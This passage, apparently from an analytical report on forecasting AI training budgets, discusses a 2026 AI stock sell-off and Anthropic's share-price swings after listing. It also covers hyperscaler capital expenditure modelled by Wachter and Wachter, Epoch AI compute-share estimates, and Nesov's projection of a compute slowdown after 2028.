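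CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026) attributes the fall in AI stocks partly to growing concern about debt-funded data centers. It also mentions proposed tariffs, rising inflation and Democratic election wins that were expected to bring more regulation. Nvidia also had its own problems, including the departure of its chief executive.

Anthropic listed its shares in the middle of this. It sold them at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, The Korea Times reports. The price then swung widely:

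| Date | Share price | Multiple of annualized third-quarter revenue | Years' revenue raised at 7% dilution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing, 19 November | $83 | 22 | 1.5 |
| Low on 25 November | $73.85 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Close on 4 December | $126 | 34 | 2.4 |

The multiple rose by 70% in nine days, although Anthropic's last reported revenue did not change. A forecaster who updated a valuation factor with each day's share price would have made large, unjustified changes to the spending forecast. Even at its lowest, the multiple was twice the stress test's value of 10.

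The December price comes from Mint's *Anthropic vs NVIDIA* (2026). On the same day, the Nasdaq fell 2.4% to 24,187 (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026), leaving it about 12% below its 6 October level.

The companies that rent out computing were under more pressure. The yield on bonds from CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, rose to almost 18%, CNA reports. At that yield, a cloud company can hardly borrow to build more capacity. The sell-off could therefore reduce the supply of compute even for AI developers that have plenty of cash.

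Still, two months of share prices are poor evidence about training budgets. Developers had ordered most of that autumn's compute long before, so any effect on spending would appear in 2027 or 2028. Anthropic was also an unusually strong company to judge investor demand by, since its quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year. OpenAI's difficulties over the same weeks suggest that investors were becoming more selective, but they were also partly due to a new model that had disappointed customers.

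A stock market correction, which is a fall of more than 10% from a recent high, doesn't usually become a bear market, which is a fall of at least 20%. Only five of the 15 corrections in the US stock market since 1983 did, a strategist notes in CBS News' *Stocks enter correction territory, driven by a deepening tech rout* (2026).

### How much do the largest companies need to earn?

Developers rent much of their compute from the hyperscalers, so a fall in those companies' investment would also affect training budgets. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates how much more productive AI must become to justify that investment. Capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. The paper puts it at $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion (3.4% of US GDP) in 2027.

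In the paper's model, a company buys equipment until the last dollar earns just enough to cover depreciation and investors' required return. Wachter and Wachter assume 25% a year for depreciation and 15% for the return. They also assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced old equipment, which implies an existing stock worth $620 billion.

Total spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2.45 trillion. The calculation treats this as the cost of expanding the stock in the first year and replacing a quarter of it in each of the next three:

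**required increase in productivity = ($2,452 billion ÷ $620 billion + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 ≈ 2.7**

The 0.75 is the part of the old stock that survives the first year. The 1.75 is the enlarged stock plus three years of replacements.

In the model, productivity has to increase 2.7-fold, and profits grow by the same factor once the equipment is in place. The stock of equipment grows to about $1.67 trillion. If each dollar of it has to earn 40 cents a year, the total return before depreciation has to rise from about $250 billion to $670 billion a year. The required productivity increase ranges from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle.

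This doesn't show that companies will earn the profits. Wachter and Wachter infer managers' beliefs from their spending, and those beliefs could be wrong. Several companies could also be building for the same customers, each expecting to win most of them.

Investment could fall sharply even if the managers are right. If AI productivity makes no further jump from 2028 to 2030, the companies will eventually need only to replace old equipment, at $441 billion a year, which is 60% less than the 2027 estimate. With one more jump, yearly investment would settle at about $1.2 trillion, and with two at $3.2 trillion. The paper gives the case with no further jump a 25% probability, but its probabilities were chosen to represent great uncertainty rather than estimated from data.

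### Outgrowing the rest of the industry

Even a company with unlimited funding would eventually run short of chips to buy. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half combined.

Suppose the top two start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI compute every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly sped up economic growth.

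If weaker companies gave up their chips in a slump, a developer with large savings could take a bigger share of the world's compute at lower prices, even while total compute grew slowly.

### A slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) calculated what would happen to training if funding stopped growing. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. The data center at Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips in 2026, which would give it about 160 times the computing power used for GPT-4, or growth of 3.55-fold a year.

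Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Nesov estimates that the cost of the largest training system rises 2.35-fold a year, while computing power per dollar improves about 1.4-fold. Abilene would cost $22 billion to $28 billion. If costs kept rising at the same rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considers barely plausible, and $770 billion in 2030.

If spending levels off after 2028, computing power grows only as fast as chips improve, by a factor of 1.4 a year. The largest systems would have become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050.

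The projection assumes that AI will not become a transformative commercial success before the money runs out. Anthropic's forecasts give a rough idea of the revenue such success would require. Writing off a $140 billion system over five years costs $28 billion a year, or about 14% of the revenue Anthropic expects in 2028. For a $770 billion system to take the same share in 2030, revenue would have to reach about $1.1 trillion.

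Commenters on Nesov's essay thought the slowdown might be milder. One suggested that Nvidia's profit margins could shrink once demand grew more slowly, making the same chips cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter expected chip production to keep growing 1.3-fold a year and chips to improve 1.2-fold a year, for combined growth of 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years.
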